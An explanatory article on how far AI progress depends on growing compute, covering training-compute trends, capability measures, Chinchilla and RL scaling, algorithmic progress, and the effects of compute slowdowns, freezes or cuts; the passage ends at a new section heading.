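# Whether AI progress depends on growing compute, and what war, economic crisis and other shocks would do to it

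## Compute, algorithms and the argument about them

Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Since about 2010, developers have increased the compute used for their leading models several-fold each year, and those models have become far better at language, programming, mathematics and many other tasks. Researchers disagree about how much of this improvement depends on growing compute. The answer matters because a war, a financial crash or a new law could interrupt the supply of AI chips or the money to buy them.

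If, from tomorrow, nobody could add to the AI chips already running, would new models still improve on old ones, and how fast?

### What the calculation is for

Researchers measure compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that OpenAI used 2×10²⁵ FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros, to train its GPT-4 model.

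Developers use compute for several kinds of work. Training compute produces a finished model. It covers the long run in which the model behind a chatbot learns from text, and the later reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good results. Experiment compute is used for trial runs. For example, a researcher with an idea for a better training recipe might train two small models, one with the idea and one without, and compare them. Inference compute runs the finished model, for instance when someone asks a chatbot to shorten an email. R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses for research and training, excluding what it uses to serve customers. Most AI chips can do any of this work, so a company that cannot buy more chips can still move some from serving customers to research.

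Models also improve through algorithmic progress, which means better methods that let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer uses 4 times as much training compute as a year ago, and its new methods are 3 times as efficient because they need only a third of the compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown 4 × 3 = 12 times. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with last year's methods on 12 times last year's compute. After two such years, effective compute would have grown 144 times.

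The formula treats compute and efficiency as independent, but much of the argument is about whether they are.

### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI estimated in a 2024 study that the training compute of "notable" models grew about 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. It counted models as notable if they were highly cited, set records, had historical importance or reached many users. For frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, growth averaged 5.3-fold a year over the whole period but slowed to about 4.2-fold around 2018. One possible reason, in which Epoch AI was not confident, is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters. The training compute of language models grew faster,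 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017, but much of that was catching up with the frontier. After they reached it around 2020, their growth fell to about 5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

Epoch AI summed all this up as growth in training compute of 4 to 5 times a year and checked the figure against known models. OpenAI released GPT-3, trained with 3×10²³ FLOP, in May 2020. Growth of 4 times a year from there gives 1×10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, and growth of 5 times a year gives 3×10²⁵. The estimate of GPT-4's training compute lies between the two.

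The trend has held since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run of known size, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,700 times the compute of GPT-3. Larger runs may exist, since Epoch AI has no estimate for many models.

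The growth in training compute has come from running more chips in parallel, from better chips and from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that run length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year and has supplied around a third of the scaling since 2018. That cannot continue for much longer, because runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense and, on current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, more slowly than the compute used in frontier training. Leading developers have outpaced chip supply partly by buying a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

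### Two measures of capability

Estimating how many years a shock would delay AI requires a scale for measuring capability and the usual rate of progress on it. Two such scales recur in the research.

The first is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, and the AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The AI's chance of success can also vary between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but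 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

AI models' time horizons, the length of the tasks they can complete, have grown so fast that they have become hard to measure. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon at about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and introduced longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth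 of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that on the new set the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizon of any single AI. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, including uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier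 for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

AI time horizons are also much longer on test tasks than in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times Google's. A horizon measured on test tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much of a job an AI can take over. It can still be used to compare models, which is what a delay estimate needs, but only if real-world ability rises in step with it. Naam argues that the gap between them is widening.

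The other scale is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models not trained to do this improved by 6 points a year. A single number can hide differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but on software-engineering benchmarks alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index. A high score does not guarantee professional competence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested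 these two models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Two positions

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues that compute drives progress both directly, through bigger training runs, and indirectly, through research. Almost all of the most impressive systems of the preceding decade, from the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, took more compute than anyone could have afforded in 1980. Simple methods repeatedly won once hardware became cheap enough, though researchers had often expected general AI to come from the right theory of intelligence. Data seems to be a looser limit than compute, because the best use of a training budget raises model size and data together, so 100 times the compute calls for only about 10 times the data. Epoch AI's 2024 study attributed about two-thirds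 of a decade's improvement in language models to scale.

Hardware growth may also drive AI progress indirectly, by leading to better algorithms, but this is less certain. In chess programs, solvers for logic problems and one branch of mathematical optimisation, better algorithms have contributed about as much as better hardware. That would be an odd coincidence if algorithms advanced through theoretical insight alone. It would be less odd if some methods work only on powerful hardware, or if finding good methods takes many experiments. In either case, hardware growth would be the underlying cause of algorithmic progress, and a halt in the supply of chips would eventually slow that progress too. Epoch AI rightly calls this conclusion speculative, since the matching rates in these few fields could also arise because money and talent flowed into hardware and software at the same time.

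The opposing view is that better algorithms, automated research and strong incentives would sustain progress even if compute stopped growing. A company that can automate human labour stands to earn enormous sums, so if it cannot buy more chips, it has a strong incentive to get more out of the ones it owns. AI systems also now do part of the research. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as before (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from going further. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic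 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The assessment describes automated research with plentiful compute, at a time when Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. Even at face value, the finding therefore does not show what would happen without new chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats the acceleration as real and dramatic but also assumes that researchers need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment compute matter about equally, and researchers must work four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace. If compute is fixed in such a model, extra labour still helps, but each addition helps less.

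The two camps can therefore agree on the formula for effective compute and on most of its history. Their main disagreement is over how fast algorithms would improve if the compute for experiments stopped growing, which nobody has observed at the frontier.

### Slowdown, freeze and cut

"Less compute" can mean a slowdown, a freeze or a cut, which have very different consequences. In a slowdown, compute still grows but at a lower rate, which could happen without any shock. Epoch AI points out that the top developers may hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which growth in their compute would depend more directly on total chip production. In a freeze, compute stays at its current level. In a cut, compute falls, as it would if data centres were destroyed or shut down, and growth may or may not resume afterwards.

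Each case in the table starts at 100 units of compute, and the old trend is a fivefold increase each year. The last column shows how much earlier compute would have reached the same level on the old trend.

| Case | After one year | After two years | Behind the old trend after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, 5 times a year | 500 | 2,500 | – |
| Slowdown to 2 times a year | 200 | 400 | 14 months |
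| Freeze | 100 | 100 | 24 months |
| Cut by half, then 5 times a year | 250 | 1,250 | 5 months |
| Cut by half, then freeze | 50 | 50 | 29 months |

Losing half of all compute overnight would set compute back by only five months if growth resumed at once, and the delay would not grow. The slowdown adds about seven months of delay for every year it lasts, so how long a disruption lasts can matter more than how severe it is. Delays in capability could be shorter or longer than these delays in compute, depending on what happens to algorithms.

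The largest training runs could also keep growing for a while after the supply of new chips stopped, if developers moved chips to them from experiments and from serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training. If a run achieved 40% of that, the site could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days, and in nine months it could do nearly thirty times as much. Developers may already have used some of this capacity for models whose training compute they have not published.

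Once that room is gone, the answer to the thought experiment depends on how fast algorithms improve. In the earlier example, effective compute grew 12-fold a year, because training compute grew 4-fold and efficiency 3-fold. Scaling laws describe a pattern in which capability rises by roughly the same amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor. On that assumption, if training compute freezes and efficiency still triples every year, progress continues at log 3 ÷ log 12, or 44%, of its former speed. If a lack of compute for experiments cuts the yearly efficiency gain to 1.5-fold, the figure is 16%. If automated research raises the gain to 9-fold, it is 88%. The 1.5 and the 9 are illustrations, not estimates, and show how much the result depends on the yearly efficiency gain, the one quantity in dispute.

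## What more compute does for a model

A developer can improve a model with extra compute by pretraining a larger model on more text, giving it more reinforcement learning, or letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers. Pretraining has the longest track record, and the best-known scaling laws come from it.

### Pretraining and the Chinchilla formula

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers score its predictions by their loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all tokens in a test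 text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens each. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

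L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A and B set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These values describe the data and methods of 2022 and are now out of date. The formula is usually named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times its size, with the same training compute.

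Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must trade model size against data. With the best split, both penalties shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b), which here is −(0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about −0.154. Ten times the compute then allows 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens, and it cuts the reducible error (the part of the loss above E) by about 30%, since 10 to the power −0.154 is 0.70.

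The table applies the formula to Chinchilla's budget of about 6×10²³ FLOP and to larger budgets. The last column shows how long it would take to reach each budget if compute grew fivefold every year.

| Training compute | Reducible error | Loss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's budget | 0.24 | 1.93 | – |
| 10 times | 0.17 | 1.86 | 17 months |
| 100 times | 0.12 | 1.81 | 34 months |
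| 1,000 times | 0.08 | 1.77 | 52 months |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining error, so the absolute gains shrink. The last row's compute is about that of the largest known training run and lies far outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested.

The original fit also contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. With their corrected values (E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37), ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%, slightly more than under the original fit. The corrected fit also supports the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla, whereas the old values implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal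 Scaling* (2025) found that the 20-to-1 rule holds even if the stated sizes of the models are wrong by up to 15%. Adopting that rule in place of an earlier one was equivalent to using 1.75 to 4 times the compute, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

In the table, ten times the compute lowers the total loss by less than 4%. The gain on useful tasks can be much larger, partly because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy to predict. Almost any model can predict the "of" in "the United States of America". The tokens that determine whether a proof or a program is right are rare, so a model can get much better at predicting them while its average loss barely changes.

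Errors also compound over long tasks. If a model can't correct its mistakes and gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 200-step task 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's own loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which argues that loss is the best single guide to progress in AI. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). OpenAI measured these losses on computer code, so they can't be compared with those in the table. As loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 37% to 47%. No formula predicts which abilities will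 appear at which loss, though Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to train the model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. This stage used little compute at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on RL for its R1-Zero model, equal to 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI then increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

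Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring the returns. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 others. Its pass rate, the share of its answers that were correct, followed an S-shaped curve:

P = P₀ + (P₁ − P₀) / (1 + (M/C)ˢ)

P is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, P₀ is the pass rate at the start, and P₁ is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. For the best recipe, s was about 2, which means a run achieves 94% of the possible gain with 4 times M and 99% with 10 times M, after which more compute adds almost nothing. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

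The ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe, and developers can raise it. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers also raised it, although they slowed early progress. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the small one using a sixth as much RL compute. Extra pretraining compute can therefore make later RL more productive, and a developer that can no longer afford larger models would probably lose some of the benefit of RL.

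Most RL runs stop well before the ceiling, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). In that range the results fit a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The rule's forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but less reliable in coding and planning. That is a short range when developers raise RL compute tenfold from one model to the next.

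### Longer reasoning and its cost

RL also teaches models to reason at length, so developers can get better answers by using more inference compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the gains from RL compute and inference compute using OpenAI's charts for AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times the inference compute raised scores from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times the RL compute raised them only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the RL compute. In general, the RL multiple is roughly the square of the inference multiple, so a gain that needs 3 times the inference compute needs about 10 times the RL compute.

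Ord then made a rougher comparison with pretraining. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* say that each whole number in the GPT series meant about 100 times the compute. Earlier estimates treat a step of that size as equivalent to 1,000 times the inference compute. At Ord's conversion rate, achieving the same step through RL alone would take a million times the RL compute.

Increasing RL at first added little to total training compute, because developers had used so little of it. In Ord's illustration, OpenAI raises RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, which increases its total training compute by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord judged that the leading developers were close to that point, and that after roughly one more tenfold increase they could no longer make gains with little extra compute. They would then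 have to rely on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. A model that reasons 30 times as long needs about 30 times the compute per answer, so a fixed stock of chips can serve only about a thirtieth as many requests.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to do tasks a model can already do. It objects that the price of any given level of capability falls quickly, that there is little data on RL, and that RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. RL can also enable a model to do tasks that it couldn't do before, however long it reasoned. The objection about data is serious because Ord's exchange rate rests mainly on a few charts from one company, which had removed the numbers from the compute axis.

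### One-off and repeatable gains

Suppose a developer with a fixed amount of training compute raises the share used for RL from 1% to 50%. RL compute rises 50-fold, which at Ord's exchange rate is equivalent to using about 7 times as much inference compute. Pretraining compute falls by about half, which by the Chinchilla formula raises the reducible error by only 11%. This is a good trade, but the developer can make it only once, since moving all the remaining compute to RL would no more than double RL compute. Under a scaling law, by contrast, every tenfold increase in compute brings the same proportional gain. In a freeze, developers could still make one-off gains but would lose these repeatable ones.

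The move to reasoning models raised capability a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning (RL), and also reports that Anthropic warned a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more RL.

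It is less clear whether the move to reasoning models and RL gave a one-off boost or a lasting one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and RL became prominent. The top score rose in a nearly straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, whereas a single jump would have lifted the index without changing its later growth. That could mean that RL is a lasting source of progress, or that a one-off gain was spread over several generations of models, since developers were scaling up RL from a tiny base for much of that time.

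Open-weight models provide some evidence, because outsiders can measure their pretraining loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the ECI score rose by 6.9 points for each year of later release. The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of the progress came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov doubts that this figure would hold for closed models, or if developers could improve only the stages after pretraining.

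### Did scaling hit a wall?

In late 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor replied in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that there was little new evidence and that it was too early to declare scaling dead. But in 2025 Ord wrote that pretraining had "stalled".

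The index gave the sceptics some support at first. Epoch AI scores GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126 and GPT-4.5, from February 2025, at 138. GPT-4.5 was the newest large model without special training in reasoning, but it scored below o1, a reasoning model two months older, which had reached 143. Scores kept rising, however, with GPT-5 reaching 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reaching 162 in June 2026. At the 6 points a year typical of models without reasoning, the top score would have risen from GPT-4.5's 138 to about 145 by then.

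Reasoning alone could explain those scores, but OpenAI's record of its models' loss suggests that pretraining also kept improving. Its models' losses have fallen below 0.8, and the decline accelerated steeply in 2026, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call remarkable in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Ord has objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, which recent models see more of in training. In Ivanov's open-weight models, the results were much the same whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't settle it for OpenAI's models.

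According to Constantin (2026, *Stanford AI100 report*), the latest report from Stanford's long-running AI100 study concluded that scaling is running into limits. If that means each further gain takes far more compute than the last, the Chinchilla formula already implied it in 2022. But it is wrong to claim that larger efforts had stopped producing better models.

Raschka points out that OpenAI plotted loss against the date, not training FLOP, so the continued fall in loss does not prove that compute caused it. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from gains in compute efficiency rather than from more compute.

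### What the index cannot separate

The ECI has the same limitation, because it measures what a model can do, not how the developer achieved it. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, scored 125 with 70 billion parameters and 129 with 405 billion. Llama 3.3, released five months later, scored 127 with 70 billion. Meta had closed about half the gap to the larger model by improving its methods rather than adding parameters, although the uncertainty in each score is larger than these differences.

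Inference compute also affects the scores. OpenAI's Pro models use more compute per answer than the standard versions and scored 2 to 3 points higher in the GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 generations. That is roughly two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

To estimate how much progress came from compute and how much from better methods, researchers must combine the index with estimates of training compute, as Epoch AI does. Those estimates are missing for many recent models. Even where they exist, compute has mostly grown as methods improved, so quite different splits between the two can fit the same data. Comparing models within a family such as Llama or Alibaba's Qwen helps to isolate the effect of compute, because the models differ in size but are built in much the same way.

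Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared small models trained with the same compute but different combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved the models as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and better designs as much as using 3.7 times. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 50 million times less compute than was used to train Grok 4.

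## Whether better algorithms depend on more compute

If compute stopped growing, further progress would have to come from better methods. The past decade is a poor guide to how fast methods would improve, because compute grew the whole time. Some methods may have looked better each year only because developers ran them at a larger scale, and others may have come from experiments that would have been impossible without the added compute.

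### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much capability should have risen from extra training compute alone and credit the remainder to better methods. The remainder includes gains from anything other than training compute, so better training data counts as algorithmic progress too. Economists measure technological progress in a similar way, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain.

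The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 Epoch AI study. It started from the Chinchilla formula, assumed that parameters and data became more effective at a steady yearly rate, and fitted that rate to hundreds of language models. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The compute actually used grew about ten-million-fold over the same period.

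Researchers still use this estimate as a benchmark, but it is very uncertain. In the 2026 Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gives the rate as 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. Ho also concedes that the estimate wrongly assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time, so the true rate could be much higher or as much as nine times lower.

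*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods more cleanly. It used the statistical technique behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared models within each of three Llama families. On the study's scale, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points. Frontier models gained about 0.30 points a year beyond what their compute explained, which is the gain expected from about 6 times as much compute. This estimate depends heavily on which family is used. The Llama 2 models alone imply 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 models alone imply 20 times, and the full range is 1 to 50 times.

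Frontier capability rose by 0.55 points a year in total. Taken at face value, the study also implies that if compute were frozen, better methods alone would sustain a little over half that rate. But this assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test.

Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI essay is that methods become 10 times more efficient each year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The essay points out that this number is odd, because GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At that rate their methods should differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, but the two designs don't look different enough for that.

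### Two changes that account for most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. In tests called ablations, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

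Most of the gains were small. A newer way of encoding the positions of words helped as much as using 1.44 times the compute. A newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) helped as much as 1.67 times the compute, and moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range helped as much as 1.87 times. The choice between common schedules for the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, made less than 5% difference.

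The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted efficiency gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. For changes made since the first Transformers of 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times. This is probably because modern components work well together, so removing one does more harm than it would in an older design. Even when the researchers included published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total gain was about 76 times, far below 22,000.

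They then checked whether the gains depended on scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and fitted a scaling law to each:

L − 1.9 = A × C⁻ᵃ

L is the loss, 1.9 is the part of it that no model can remove, C is training compute, and A and a are constants. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute to match a mediocre Transformer and 29 times to match a better one. With these exponents, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time compute rises tenfold. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, a better method whose advantage grows with compute. The modern and 2017-style Transformers had nearly the same exponent (0.093 and 0.089), so the changes between them help about equally at any scale.

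The other scale-dependent change corrected earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and little into more data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the old advice wastes almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but it uses 3.7 times as much as needed at 1.3×10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023, and about 18 times as much at 10²⁴ FLOP.

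Extrapolating all this to the 2023 level gives the following gains.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times |
| Together | about 3,360 times |

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

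Measured progress in algorithms can therefore come from added compute alone. Suppose a developer adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only added compute. Its methods would seem to improve every year when measured against an LSTM, even though they had not changed. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern Transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary Transformers. Gains of this kind would stop at once if compute were frozen.

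We can roughly estimate what would remain by imagining that developers already had the Transformer in 2017 and used 2023's compute from then on. The other changes in the table would have improved efficiency by 3.7 × 2.6, or nearly 10 times, over six years. That is about 1.5 times a year, half the rate in the 2024 study.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar comparison using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which gave higher figures. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the path of growing compute, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from one change, the switch to Transformers.

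### How far to trust the result

The largest Transformer in the scaling runs had about 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. Applying the results to 2023's models means extrapolating across a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so their large share is better established than the size of the total. But that share was estimated using LSTMs, which few people have tried to tune at scale, and better tuning might have narrowed their gap with Transformers.

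The study also covers only pretraining up to 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning. It includes no experiments on data, and better data might explain why the 2024 estimate is 6.5 times the study's total.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of the measured gains came from better training data, and Patel and Han's later experiments with small models supported this. According to the Epoch AI essay, capabilities also rose in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

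A compute freeze could still slow progress in data. Patel and Han point out that most of the datasets they tested are selections from the same collection of web pages, and that filtering can only improve a fixed collection so much. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have the capacity to learn from poorer text. Forethought cites a study that found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. But companies can also pay experts to write new material, which depends more on money than on chips.

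Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understate the role of scale. They count mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought cites two studies, one estimating a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and the other a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

Reinforcement learning may behave in the same way. Training can reward a model for solving a problem only if the model sometimes solves it, and a model that is too small may never do so. Forethought thinks the benefits probably depend strongly on scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain changes with compute for pretraining, but nobody has done this for reinforcement learning.

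### Finding new methods also takes compute

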